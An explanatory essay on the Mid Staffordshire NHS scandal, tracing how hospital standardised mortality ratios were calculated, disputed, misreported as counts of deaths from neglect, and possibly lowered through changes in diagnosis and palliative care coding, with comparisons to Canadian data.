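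Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into what had gone wrong. The first, in 2009 and 2010, mainly heard from patients and their families. The second was the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, and its report has a chapter on how officials had handled the ratio. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated English hospitals at the time, described what was meanwhile happening on the wards in *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009).

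### How 114 became 127

The trust could have followed its ratio long before the newspapers printed it. In February 2006 it bought Dr Foster Intelligence's monitoring tool, which updated the ratio every month and broke it down by diagnosis. Staff opened the tool 52 times in March 2006, while the company was training them, but the average over the period to March 2008 was only about eight times a month. The minutes of a January 2007 meeting describe the death rate linked to the day of admission as "still phenomenal after a 56 month period". The members asked a doctor to find out why it was high at weekends.

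Early in 2007 a Dr Foster representative visited the trust to discuss the next *Good Hospital Guide*. The tool then showed a ratio of 114 for 2005/06, above the 95% limit. She said she couldn't say whether the guide would class the trust as high, because the company would rebase the ratios before publishing them, but she understood that the trust was not among the ten highest. In February a management committee noted the 114 and suggested that coding might explain it.

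The *Daily Telegraph* published the guide on 24 April. It listed the trust's ratio for 2005/06 as 127, the fourth highest in England. Six of the ten highest ratios belonged to trusts in the West Midlands, and George Eliot Hospital had the highest in the region, at 143.

The two figures for Stafford described the same year, so the ratio rose from 114 to 127 because the estimate of expected deaths fell, not because more patients had died. With about 878 deaths, a ratio of 114 implies 770 expected deaths and a ratio of 127 implies 691, about 80 fewer.

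Part of this change came from rebasing, which raises a hospital's ratio when death rates fall elsewhere. Dr Foster gave trusts no advance estimate of the adjustment, so managers who had been watching the old figure saw all of it at once.

The company had also changed its model to account for more factors, including patients' other illnesses and palliative care. Roger Taylor, the company's co-founder, told the Inquiry that the new method was more accurate where the coding was correct but could penalise a trust with weaker coding.

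Suppose, for example, that 20% of pneumonia patients of a certain age die. Half of the patients also have heart failure, and their risk of death is 28%, while the others' risk is 12%. A typical hospital with 100 such patients has 20 expected deaths under either method. If a hospital's coders never record heart failure, the new model treats all 100 of its patients as lower-risk and predicts only 12 deaths. With 20 actual deaths, its ratio rises from 100 to 167, although its patients and their care are the same as everyone else's.

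### The trust looks for a coding error

The managers therefore had some reason to suspect the coding. In May they looked at the ratios for separate diagnoses and found several extreme values, including 301 for syncope (fainting) and 220 for abdominal pain in 2005/06. Few people die of fainting, so if a patient collapses, is coded as having fainted, and then dies of an illness that doctors identify later, an ordinary death is counted as a very unexpected one.

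On 4 June a committee decided to review the notes of every patient who had died in 2006/07 and check the codes. It also banned the codes for fainting and abdominal pain for patients leaving hospital. Staff reviewed nine of the 14 deaths in the fainting group and changed the code for six. They reviewed six of the 11 deaths in the abdominal pain group and changed the code for all six. While reviewing the notes, they did not judge whether the patients had received good care.

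Recoding a death moves it to another diagnosis group, where the model may predict a higher risk of death. That would lower the ratio without explaining why the patient died. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, an analyst at the Healthcare Commission, objected in a 2008 email that "despite coding variations or imprecision, these patients are dying of something".

On 7 June the trust's board received a report that compared its crude death rates for the last two years, 1.5% and 1.3% of admissions, with a national range of 1.5% to 3%. The report concluded that there were no obvious major problems with overall mortality. A crude rate depends heavily on how many patients come for minor treatment, a distortion the ratio was designed to remove. Jarman told the Inquiry that the 1.3% should have been 1.9%. He calculated that the trust's death rate among emergency and other unplanned admissions, where most deaths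 occur, was 9% above the national average in 2005/06 and 30% above it in 2006/07.

Dr Foster unintentionally made matters worse when it apologised to the trust for how it had handled the change, suggested weak coding as one possible explanation, and offered to help improve the data. Taylor told the Inquiry that coding alone was extremely unlikely to explain such a high ratio. The company never told its customers this because it could not be certain and wanted to settle arguments about the data first. Francis thought a polite reminder to investigate patient safety as well would have been enough.

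In July Martin Yeates, the trust's chief executive, wrote to the regional health authority that Dr Foster had confirmed the trust's mortality was at the low end nationally. Dr Foster had only supplied crude figures at the trust's request. Francis put the mistake down to Yeates's poor grasp of the statistics and did not think he meant to mislead. Later that month two doctors told a management committee that coding had caused the poor result, and from then on the trust told other organisations that it had no problem with mortality.

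### The regional authority doubts the ratio

The West Midlands Strategic Health Authority oversaw the region's trusts. On the day the guide came out, its director of performance, Steve Allen, sent colleagues an analysis. If the ratios were right, he wrote, the region's hospitals had about 2,000 more deaths in a year than expected, or about 3% of all deaths in the West Midlands. He found the figure "shocking" but hard to believe as a measure of failures in care.

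He had several reasons. The region's death rates were about what its population's age and other characteristics would predict. Deaths within 30 days of certain operations were only slightly above the national average. An unusually high share of the region's deaths also happened in hospital, perhaps because there was little palliative care elsewhere, and he estimated that this could account for a quarter of the excess.

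These were sensible checks on the regional total, but they could show very little about Stafford. Stafford's 171 excess deaths were about a quarter of 1% of all deaths in the West Midlands, far too few to show in regional figures. Low ratios at other hospitals could also offset them. Allen acknowledged that even if the shortage of palliative care explained a quarter of the excess, the rest remained unexplained.

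Allen also told the Inquiry that he could not conceive that half the deaths at George Eliot Hospital were avoidable. The hospital's ratio of 143 doesn't imply that, because even if poor care had caused every excess death, those deaths would be 30% of the total. He had treated the ratio as a count of avoidable deaths, and he became more sceptical of it because that count seemed absurd. His objection doesn't rule out the more modest reading that something at these hospitals needed explaining.

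Authority staff met the affected trusts in May and summarised five trusts' explanations for the authority's board. All five blamed coding and said they had found no dubious clinical practice. Stafford's managers came well prepared, which reassured the officials. The authority asked for action plans and accepted them, but did not check that the trust was carrying them out.

In June 2007 the authority asked two statisticians from Birmingham University, Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed, to test whether the excess deaths were real. Both had argued in the *Lancet* in 2004 that outsiders should not use league tables of outcomes to judge the quality of hospital care, and Lilford later published the general case against hospital-wide mortality ratios with Peter Pronovost. Francis found no evidence that the authority chose the two statisticians for their views, and he thought it reasonable to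 commission a study of such a disputed measure. But he objected that the authority did so little else. He compared it to the owner of a nuclear power station who hears of a possible radiation leak and challenges the informant's credibility instead of inspecting the plant.

### What the Birmingham study could show

Lilford and Mohammed delivered their report in June 2008, four months late and three months after the regulator had opened its own investigation. They examined five possible explanations.

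First, they concluded that incomplete coding had seriously undermined the ratios at Stafford and at George Eliot, though they could study only four trusts and called the finding preliminary. The authority's staff summarised the result by saying that coding explained about 30% of the variation between hospitals. Second, hospitals in areas with less community care for dying people tended to have higher ratios.

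The researchers then looked for signs of failing organisations. Hospitals where staff and patients were more satisfied generally had lower mortality, although the study couldn't show that one caused the other. Stafford was among the lowest 10% of trusts nationally for job satisfaction, quality of supervision and organisational climate. Its patient survey scores were much better than average, and it was in the top fifth for respect and dignity. But in the Healthcare Commission's own 2007 inpatient survey, the trust was in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions, including whether patients felt staff treated them with respect and dignity.

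Fourth, they found no systematic relationship between the ratio and the quality of care. Last, they argued that Dr Foster's method was unfit for use because it was full of the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a risk factor such as an emergency admission is equally dangerous at every hospital.

The finding on quality of care was much weaker than the argument about constant risk. The researchers could not recruit full-time nurses to collect the data and reviewed only two of the four higher-risk conditions they had planned to study. They judged care by whether staff had completed certain steps, such as a brain scan for a stroke patient. At Stafford, the two groups they tested had ratios of 109 and 113. They did not test the groups in which Stafford's ratio was especially high, so the study could not have detected any poor care in those groups.

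The researchers did review the notes of 231 patients in low-risk groups who died at George Eliot. In 69 cases (30%) they found problems that may have contributed to the death, and in seven more (3%) they found problems that had caused the death of a patient who might have survived. Francis suggested that the review showed how a high ratio could bring such problems to light. But without a similar review at a hospital with an ordinary ratio, nobody could say whether George Eliot's results were unusual. Hogan and colleagues later judged 3.6% of deaths preventable in a sample from across the range of English trusts, though they used a different scale and did not restrict their sample to low-risk patients.

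When the study reached the authority's board, one director suggested it should comfort patients choosing a hospital. Francis thought the board had largely valued it as a defence of the trusts' reputations. He was careful not to blame the researchers, who had never ruled out poor care as a cause of a high ratio, and he declined to judge the statistical dispute.

In his evidence to the Inquiry on that dispute, Jarman showed that Stafford's ratio had been significantly high in nearly every quarter since 1996. In 2005/06 it was significantly high in 13 of the 56 diagnosis groups and significantly low in none. Dr Foster had also calculated the ratio for the authority in three ways, getting 127, 120 and 116. Francis concluded that the problem should not have been put down to coding alone. But all of these analyses relied on the hospital's own records, so statistics alone could not settle the dispute.

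There were signs of trouble besides the ratio. Peter Shanahan, the authority's finance director, told the Inquiry that the published ratio had not unduly concerned him because there were no others. Yet in June 2007 the authority itself had rated the trust "red" for quality and safety because of its ratio and its high rate of hospital infections. That year the Royal College of Surgeons also criticised the trust's general surgery department, according to Lintern, a journalist who covered the scandal for the *Health Service Journal*. In October a nurse in the emergency department, Helene Donnelly, raised concerns about care, and colleagues told her to watch her back.

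In the same month, Monitor, the regulator that decided which trusts could become more independent "foundation trusts", interviewed Shanahan about Stafford's application. Its minutes record him as confirming that there were no concerns about quality. He doubted he would have put it that way, but nobody from the authority mentioned the ratio, and the trust gained foundation status.

Cynthia Bower, the authority's chief executive at the time, later regretted that the Birmingham researchers had audited notes without observing care or interviewing patients, who might have revealed what the regulator eventually saw. Checking the wards would have been reasonable even if the sceptics were right about the ratio. In the model that Girling, Lilford and colleagues later published, at most 9% of flagged hospitals would be among those with the most preventable deaths. That means at least ten wasted ward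 visits for each useful one, which is a poor success rate for ranking hospitals in a newspaper but a reasonable one for deciding where to send inspectors for a few days.

### The alerts and the investigation

The Healthcare Commission had started monitoring death rates itself in the summer of 2007. It also received copies of alerts from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College, the academic group behind the ratio. The unit checked each month for a doubling in the odds of death for a particular diagnosis or operation. Between July and November, the two programmes produced seven alerts about Stafford. They concerned operations on the small intestine, aneurysms, abdominal infections, diabetes, epilepsy, the repair of burst or swollen arteries, and a miscellaneous group of circulatory diseases.

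None of the seven alerts was strong evidence. The four from Imperial concerned between four and twelve excess deaths each, and two of them had a lower confidence limit below 100, so they could have been due to chance. The Commission asked the trust for explanations. Yeates replied that all the patients in the first alert had been at higher risk, and he promised a report. The Commission wrote twice more but never received it.

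On 23 January 2008 Commission staff reviewed everything they held on the trust. They found possible innocent explanations for several of the alerts, such as miscoded operations and patients counted twice. They also noticed that mortality was rising among emergency patients and falling among patients with planned admissions, which could make the rise hard to see in the overall figure. Five days later they wrote to the trust asking for information to help them decide whether to investigate.

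A copy went to the regional authority, where Allen suggested asking the Commission to justify its alerts because they would produce so many false alarms. Anna Walker, the Commission's chief executive, told the Inquiry that she found this attitude odd. She had said repeatedly that the statistics were a reason to ask questions that needed answers, not grounds for condemning the trust.

In its answers, the trust blamed its records but gave too little detail to support the claim. This response and complaints from local people persuaded the Healthcare Commission to open a full investigation in March 2008. Many of the complaints had come through Cure the NHS, a group that café owner Julie Bailey founded in November 2007 after her mother died in the hospital. Francis credited the discovery partly to attention to the mortality figures, but mainly to the persistence of these patients and relatives.

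### What inspectors found

The investigators and their outside advisers worked until October 2008 and interviewed more than 300 people. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted them, 99 had criticisms or described poor experiences, though the Commission cautioned that they were not a representative sample. The Commission calculated a standardised mortality ratio between 127 and 145 for adults admitted as emergencies in each of the three years from 2005/06. Mortality was not high among planned admissions.

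In the emergency department, receptionists could not see the waiting room, and nurses did not regularly check on the patients there. To get patients out within the government's four-hour target, managers pressed junior doctors to make quick decisions and moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor complaints. After 9pm the most senior surgical doctor in the hospital was often inexperienced. In the assessment unit, where patients went next, nurses worked with heart monitors they had not learned to read, and sometimes the monitors were switched off.

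Patients who broke a hip on a Friday might wait until Monday or Tuesday for surgery. On each of those days they could go many hours without food or drink in case a theatre became free, and some missed essential medicines. The trust had no effective system for preventing blood clots, and some patients died when clots reached their lungs. Relatives described unanswered call bells and patients lying for hours in wet or soiled sheets.

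Some of these failures could plausibly have killed people and raised the ratio, while others caused pain and humiliation that would not show up in any mortality statistic. The Commission also reviewed the notes of 30 patients who had died and found at least one unsatisfactory element of treatment or monitoring in many of them. It did not estimate how many of the 30 would have lived with better care, so its evidence showed that care was dangerous but not how many deaths it caused.

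### The 400 to 1,200 figure

Most people who heard of the scandal heard that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died of neglect. That range was in a draft of the Commission's 2009 report. Lintern reports that the Commission's chairman, Ian Kennedy, removed it after the head of Monitor and the Health Secretary raised concerns. Kennedy denied that they had put pressure on him. The BBC's *Stafford Hospital deaths figure removed from report* says he told the Inquiry that the decision was his own and that the idea of excess deaths "would not be understood".

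Someone leaked the range to the press before the report came out, and newspapers kept repeating it. Readers therefore saw it without the Commission's explanation of what it meant or any account of how it was calculated. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013) notes that Jarman did not recognise the range, although he had calculated the excess deaths that the Inquiry used.

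Francis's first inquiry had warned in 2010 against using the ratio to predict the real number of avoidable deaths (HSJ, *Don't use death rates to predict real deaths, Mid Staffs inquiry warns*). It also asked the Department of Health to set up an independent group on how to calculate and publish the statistics (Digital Health, *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul*, 2010). The official ratio, the SHMI, grew out of that work. The warning had little effect on reporting. In a February 2013 news story archived by News Sniffer, journalists wrote that an estimated 400 to 1,200 patients "died as a result of poor care" over 50 months.

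Francis rejected this reading again in 2013, calling it "misleading and a potential misuse of the figures". The excess deaths at Stafford could reflect poor care, chance, illnesses missing from the records, or people dying in hospital because they had no hospice to go to. Nobody had reviewed the case notes of more than a small sample of the patients.

A witness at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), which examined the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, described another difficulty with the phrase "excess deaths". By this definition, about half of all hospitals will always have excess deaths, because they are above the average. The witness regretted having used the phrase.

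The number is also unstable. Jarman gave Francis's first inquiry one table of deaths at Stafford and gave the second an updated version, after changes to the system that produced it. For the three years that the Commission investigated, they differ as follows:

| Year | Actual deaths, first table | Expected | Excess | Actual deaths, later table | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 878 | 707 | 171 | 879 | 749 | 130 |
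| 2006/07 | 870 | 683 | 187 | 853 | 693 | 160 |
| 2007/08 | 947 | 813 | 134 | 946 | 836 | 110 |
| Total | 2,695 | 2,203 | 492 | 2,678 | 2,278 | 400 |

The second table shows 92 fewer excess deaths than the first. Of that difference, 17 came from a lower count of actual deaths and 75 from a higher number of expected deaths. The excess is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 3.4% rise in expected deaths accounted for most of a 19% fall in the excess. Chance adds further uncertainty of about 100 deaths in either direction, so the range is roughly 390 to 590 for the first table and 300 to 500 for the second. Both ranges are well below 1,200. Jarman's first table does contain an excess of 1,197, but that is the total for the twelve years from 1996/97.

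Even careful writers mistook the excess for a count of victims. Lintern included the 400 to 1,200 figure in a list of myths about the scandal, then offered 492 as the "actual" number of excess deaths. In an essay in the London Review of Books, Paul Taylor used the same 492 to answer Lilford and Mohammed, who had argued that the ratio is a reliable guide to care only if at least 15% of deaths are avoidable. The excess at Stafford was 18% of all its deaths, so Taylor suggested that the ratio could detect failing hospitals because they were worse than anyone had imagined. His argument is circular because it assumes that every excess death at Stafford was avoidable, and whether the ratio measures avoidable deaths is the question in dispute. In the later version of the model, the 15% is also an average for hospitals in general, so one very bad hospital would not meet it.

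The sceptics at the regional authority and the journalists who printed the figure of 1,200 deaths both assumed that a mortality ratio is meant to count people killed by poor care. The sceptics found the count unbelievable and set the ratio aside, while the journalists believed it. Neither response is justified if a high ratio is only a reason to examine the care.

Jarman's later table also covers 2008/09, when the trust had 818 deaths against 888 expected, a ratio of 92 with a 95% confidence interval entirely below 100. If the difference between actual and expected deaths were a count of victims, this would mean that the hospital had saved 70 lives. Yet in the first months of that year, conditions in the emergency department alarmed the Commission's inspectors so much that they called an urgent meeting with the chief executive and demanded immediate action. The trust had also begun to code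 far more of its dying patients as receiving palliative care, which raised the number of expected deaths. The Inquiry heard long arguments about why the coding had changed. Francis concluded that a high ratio should lead to an examination of care, but that "positive results cannot be taken as confirmation of good quality care".

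## How can a mortality ratio fall when care has not improved?

Between 2007/08 and 2008/09, Stafford's mortality ratio fell from 113 to 92, although inspectors were still finding dangerous care there. The ratio falls when observed deaths fall or when expected deaths rise, and a hospital can change either number without treating any patient better.

Whether a ratio rises or falls, it therefore helps to look at observed and expected deaths separately before looking for a cause. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for the Shropshire and Telford trust, whose HSMR rose from 99 to 118 in a year. The rise was larger at one of its two hospitals, and observed deaths had held steady. Expected deaths had fallen, so it made more sense to check the records before the care on the wards.

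### Four ways to lower the ratio

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 observed deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, and it makes four changes while other hospitals change nothing. All numbers here are invented.

| Change | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 patients gain a palliative care code, which raises their predicted risk from 25% to 60% | 1,000 | 1,070 | 93 |
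| Coders record more secondary illnesses for 1,000 patients, which raises their risk from 10% to 15% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 95 |
| Coders change the primary diagnosis of 100 patients from pneumonia to sepsis, which raises their risk from 25% to 40% | 1,000 | 1,015 | 99 |
| 50 dying patients go to a hospice instead of staying on the ward | 950 | 1,000 | 95 |
| All four | 950 | 1,135 | 84 |

With all four changes, the ratio of an exactly average hospital falls below the lower 99.8% control limit, which is about 91 at this size. Readers of the published figure would take the hospital for one of the safest in the country.

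**Palliative care codes** raise expected deaths without changing observed deaths, at least in the HSMR as England used it from 2007 to 2024. Whether a patient gets the code depends on a judgement. Downar, Sibbald and Lazar, who work in Canadian hospitals, say the difficulty of defining and applying the word "palliative" is one reason the ratio is so hard to interpret. Staff also often make this judgement late in a patient's stay. If they miss an infection and a patient becomes too ill to save, a palliative care team may look after her in her last days, and the code then makes her death look expected.

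Recording more **secondary illnesses** has the same effect. Coding depth is the average number of diagnoses coders record for each admission. When it increases, patients look sicker and expected deaths rise, which lowers the ratio.

Changing a patient's primary diagnosis can move them into a diagnosis group with a higher risk of death. This raises expected deaths but leaves observed deaths the same, so the ratio falls. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* gives this as an example of why critics think mortality ratios are open to gaming, which means improving a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. In the HSMR, coders can also move a death out of the 56 diagnosis groups it covers, which removes one observed death but only a fraction of an expected one.

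Discharging patients to die elsewhere lowers observed deaths in the HSMR but not expected deaths, because the patients' predicted risk remains in the total. The SHMI mostly prevents this by also counting deaths soon after discharge. It ignores palliative codes too, but it still depends on the recorded primary diagnosis and secondary illnesses.

All of these changes can be honest. Many dying people would rather be in a hospice, and a hospital that starts recording its patients' heart failure makes its records more accurate. The ratio falls whether coders correct an omission or exaggerate.

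The benefit of recording more illnesses also depends on other hospitals doing less of it. Analysts keep resetting the national average to 100, so a hospital's ratio will rise if its coding stays the same while others record more illnesses. This gives even scrupulous managers a reason to record more.

### Jarman's charge against three trusts

Jarman told the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry that palliative coding explained why the mortality ratios of three West Midlands trusts, Mid Staffordshire, Walsall and George Eliot, had fallen between 2007 and 2008. He called it "manipulative coding". The Inquiry's lawyers wrote a 50-page summary of the evidence that followed.

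Paul Taylor's essay in the London Review of Books reports that none of the deaths at the Stafford trust had a palliative code in the last quarter of 2007, but 34% did in the third quarter of 2008. By the end of 2008 only five trusts in England had a palliative coding rate above 25%, and three of them were the trusts Jarman named.

Hospitals may have used the palliative code more often because of national guidance, rather than to lower their mortality ratios. In March 2007 the body that set coding rules told coders to use the code for patients who had a condition with "no effective treatment" and support from a specialist palliative care team. Jarman thought this extended the code to people who were not terminally ill and were less likely to die than the patients who had received it before.

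Jarman was suspicious because of the timing. The three West Midlands trusts increased their palliative coding about a year after the guidance changed, around the time the Healthcare Commission announced its investigation of Stafford. He said the increase could not be real unless they had become "terminal care hospitals" overnight. Medway, a trust in Kent that was also among the five, began as soon as the guidance changed. The analytics company CHKS had advised it that it was underusing the code, and it raised its palliative coding from zero to 40% of deaths within three months, and eventually to about half. The Inquiry heard general agreement that Medway had been careless rather than dishonest.

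George Eliot's medical director passed on his predecessor's explanation that coding practice had changed for reasons unrelated to the investigation. He also disputed Jarman's figure of a 46% increase and said the rise was in line with the national one. Jarman replied that he was counting palliative codes among patients who had died, while the trust was counting them among all patients. Both figures could be right, because if 2% of a hospital's patients die and coders add the code to nearly half of those who died, the share of all patients with the code rises by less than one percentage point.

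Walsall gave a much fuller account, which Jarman himself called "impressive". After newspapers published its high ratio in April 2007, the trust reviewed its coding and found that it was underusing palliative codes. Managers told coders to correct this, but the coders misread the instruction and began adding the codes to patients who should not have had them. The trust later corrected the instruction and the practice, and denied trying to lower its ratio.

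Walsall did not dispute Jarman's numbers, and its own graph showed the ratio falling while the coders were overusing the code. If Walsall's account is right, the coding misunderstanding probably helped make the hospital look safer, but it is unclear by how much, because Walsall was also taking other steps to reduce its ratio. Jarman did not pursue his suggestions about Walsall or George Eliot after both replied.

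### The argument over Stafford

Mid Staffordshire's managers accepted that the trust's coding had changed but maintained that mortality had really fallen as well. They said the trust had improved its care for dying patients, which made it easier for coders to tell which cases were palliative.

The trust's coding manager said she had found a badly run department and set out to correct it. From February 2008 she personally coded every death, out of respect for the people who had died. She repeatedly denied trying to lower the ratio and said the change had begun before the investigation was announced in March. But the Commission had already written to the trust in January to help it decide whether to investigate, so the dates are consistent both with her account and with an attempt to lower the ratio in response to the Commission's scrutiny.

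Jarman pointed out that the earlier reports on the department's failings, which the manager relied on, had not mentioned palliative coding. He also compared the three trusts with nine others that Mid Staffordshire and CHKS had chosen as a peer group in January 2007. Palliative coding rose much faster at the three trusts than in the peer group, and the peer group did not show the fall seen in Stafford's ratio. The trust answered that it had never thought the nine were representative.

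Francis noted that none of these witnesses was independent. The trust's staff were defending their own work, and Jarman was defending a method he had spent years developing. Francis accepted Jarman's statistical case that coding at Stafford had changed far more than it had nationally or in the peer group, but he did not accept the accusation that went with it. Jarman conceded that his analyses could not prove why coding had changed.

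Francis thought it unlikely that the staff had a sophisticated plan to falsify data, and much more likely that they wanted to correct known faults in the coding. He found no sign that the three trusts had acted together, and thought each had probably reacted to its own bad ratio. But he concluded that it was "impossible to rule out the possibility of 'gaming'", because changes in coding could plainly produce artificial changes in the ratio.

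He also criticised the defence that high ratios were only a coding problem. If a hospital's codes are wrong, both the hospital and its regulators have unreliable information about its patients. He saw the trust's weak data management as a sign that it was not supervising its clinical care properly.

### Where the hip fractures went

Jarman also took the primary diagnosis groups with the highest crude death rates at Stafford in 2007/08 and compared them with the same groups a year later.

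| Diagnosis group | Fall in use as primary diagnosis | Ratio in 2007/08 | Ratio in 2008/09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed arteries outside the heart | 8.9% | 112 | 70 |
| Non-infectious gastroenteritis | 12.2% | 65 | 13 |
| Urinary tract infection | 13.3% | 62 | 6 |
| Acute bronchitis | 18% | 96 | 24 |
| Fractures other than hip | 31.7% | 135 | 33 |
| Cardiac arrest | 52.9% | 119 | 13 |
| Rectal cancer | 62.5% | 136 | 20 |
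| Hip fracture | 69.8% | 259 | 93 |

The Inquiry's table prints the fall for cardiac arrest as 116 points, which does not match its own figures of 119 and 13.

The coding manager explained the hip fractures by saying that the rules required coders to record the main condition during the stay, which could differ from the reason for admission. If an old man came in with a broken hip and then spent weeks in hospital with pneumonia, pneumonia would become his primary diagnosis.

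Suppose 100 patients arrive with broken hips, the model predicts 10 deaths, and 26 of them die. The ratio for hip fractures is 260. A coder reviews the deaths and changes the primary diagnosis for 18 of them to pneumonia, for which the model predicts a 30% risk of death. The hip group now has 82 patients, 8 deaths and 8.2 expected deaths, so its ratio falls to 98 and no longer looks dangerous. The pneumonia group gains 18 deaths and 5.4 expected ones. The same 26 of the original 100 patients have died, but their expected deaths rise from 10 to 13.6, so the overall ratio falls from 260 to 191.

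Recoding of this kind can also hide poor care. If a patient at Stafford caught pneumonia during one of the long waits for hip surgery, the hospital may have been partly responsible. But once pneumonia was coded as the primary diagnosis, the model would treat it as a condition he already had on admission and predict a higher risk of death.

The manager gave a different explanation for cardiac arrest. She said that the term was inexact and that coders had largely stopped using it. She also said that the hospital had previously recorded people who were dead on arrival as admissions. Correcting that error removes deaths from the observed count, so the ratio falls for a legitimate reason.

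Some of the new ratios are implausibly low. A ratio of 6 for urinary infections means one death where the model predicted about 17. If coders had moved patients out of that group at random, observed and expected deaths would have fallen together and the ratio would have stayed about the same. Moving about 13% of the cases could lower it from 62 to 6 only if those cases included nearly everyone who died. That could happen without any intent to deceive when a new manager recodes the deaths and leaves the survivors' records to her colleagues. Jarman conceded that coding only the deaths differently could have a disproportionate effect.

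The table is limited evidence about the whole hospital. Jarman chose groups with high death rates in the first year, and some of those rates would have fallen the next year by chance. Francis noted that the pattern did not hold for the diagnoses with the most deaths, which most influence the overall ratio.

### What the yearly totals can show

Jarman's later table of total deaths at Stafford can be used to test his accusation. Between 2007/08 and 2008/09, observed deaths fell from 946 to 818 and expected deaths rose from 836 to 888. The rise in expected deaths alone would have lowered the ratio from 113 to 107, and the fall in observed deaths alone would have lowered it to 98. Most of the actual fall, to 92, therefore came from fewer observed deaths, which neither palliative codes nor extra secondary diagnoses can produce.

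Even the rise in expected deaths may have had nothing to do with coding. Expected deaths were 5.1% of admissions in both years, so admissions must have grown by about 6%, or roughly 1,000 patients. At 5.1%, another 1,000 patients add about 51 expected deaths, almost the entire increase.

This does not rule out an effect from coding either. In less than a year, Stafford went from using no palliative codes to using them for 34% of its deaths. That should have raised its average predicted risk, but the average did not rise. The extra patients may have offset the increase if most had minor illnesses, or the model may have given the palliative code less weight as hospitals elsewhere used it more. In either case, the average would have been below 5.1% without the new codes, but we can't tell from the table how far below.

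The 128 fewer observed deaths are also hard to interpret. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the drop is about three times what random variation would typically produce. Care may have improved while investigators were watching. The hospital may also have stopped counting people who were dead on arrival, sent more dying patients elsewhere, or coded some deaths to diagnoses outside the 56 groups. Telling these explanations apart would require counting everyone who died in the hospital or soon after leaving it, whatever their diagnosis.

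### When the same code means different things

Jarman's opponents also thought coding distorted the ratios, but in the opposite direction. They argued that poor coding had made hospitals like Stafford look worse than they were. The Birmingham researchers commissioned by the regional health authority published this argument on 18 March 2009, the day the Health Secretary presented the Healthcare Commission's findings on Stafford to Parliament.

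*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) shows how the constant risk fallacy applies to coding, using the example of two hospitals with identical patients and care and 1,500 deaths each. Each patient has a score from 0 to 6 for other illnesses. Hospital A records the scores correctly and has a ratio of 100. Hospital B misses many illnesses, so the model predicts only 743 deaths and B's ratio is 202.

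Without adjustment, the two hospitals would have correctly looked the same. Adjustment made the comparison worse because the score measured illness at one hospital and both illness and clerical effort at the other. If B's coders coded as thoroughly as A's, its ratio would halve with no change in care.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for this effect in records from four West Midlands hospitals, including Stafford and George Eliot. They tested whether any risk factor was still associated with more or fewer deaths at a particular hospital after accounting for each patient's predicted risk from the Dr Foster model. They found such differences for emergency admission and the Charlson index, which scores other illnesses, but not for sex or deprivation.

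For the Charlson index, coding is the likely explanation. The hospital with the lowest ratio, University Hospital North Staffordshire, had the deepest coding and the highest average Charlson score, yet its patients did not look sicker on other measures, such as length of stay. As coding became deeper at all four hospitals, the differences between them shrank, and by 2007 they were no longer statistically significant. But the 2007 data covered only seven months, which would also have made a real difference harder to detect.

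The argument about emergency admissions is weaker. The researchers argue that some hospitals admit many people with minor problems and send them home the same day, partly to meet waiting-time targets in emergency departments. These patients count as emergencies, so the model overestimates their risk of death, which lowers the hospital's ratio. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from about 10% to 20% across the hospitals.

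That difference is too small to explain the results. In the pooled data, 46 in 1,000 same-day emergency patients died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of those who stayed longer. Raising the same-day share from 10% to 20% would lower the average death rate among emergency patients only from about 101 to 95 per 1,000. Yet the odds of death for emergency patients were 38% to 355% higher than the model accounted for, with the largest excess at Stafford in 2006/07.

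Stafford's emergency care was also where the Healthcare Commission found the most serious failings. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that a risk factor can appear more dangerous at one hospital because that hospital treats such patients badly, in which case the high ratio is correct, and that no statistical method can separate this explanation from the others. Part of the excess probably came from the model, since all four hospitals had an excess, including the one with the lowest ratio. But at Stafford, some of what Mohammed and colleagues treat as bias may have been the poor care that the ratio was supposed to detect.

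In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), Aylin, Bottle and Jarman of Imperial replied that the question was how much the errors mattered in practice. They agreed that poor coding affects the ratios but called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. One way to measure the effect is to calculate every trust's ratio with and without the adjustment for patients' other illnesses. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, removing the adjustment changed the HSMR by more than five points at only 16% of trusts.

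For about one trust in six, that is enough to matter if the trust's ratio is near a control limit. It would not have brought Stafford's ratio of 127 close to the average unless Stafford was affected far more than most. The researchers had studied only four hospitals and asked others to repeat the work nationally.

### Palliative coding in Canada

Canada offers a larger test of how hospitals respond when they know their ratios will be public. The Canadian ratio leaves out patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care, so recoding a dying patient this way removes one death from the observed count and less than one from the expected count. The national health information institute announced in 2007 that it would publish ratios for large hospitals, and did so that November. Ratios then fell, and the public took this as a sign that publication was working.

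In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox analysed 12.6 million hospital stays from every province except Quebec. The average ratio was 8.55 points lower in 2008–2010 than in 2004–2006. Over the same period, the number of patients with palliative care as their main diagnosis rose from about what a model predicted to almost 50% above it. The model allowed for factors such as patients' age, length of stay and whether they had cancer that had spread.

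The researchers then recalculated the ratio with the palliative patients put back. Many of those records listed no other diagnosis from which to estimate a risk of death, so they tried several methods. The largest fall any method gave was 6.35 points. One method gave a rise of 2.30 points, which meant that palliative coding accounted for all of the apparent improvement. The researchers cautiously concluded that it accounted for at least a quarter.

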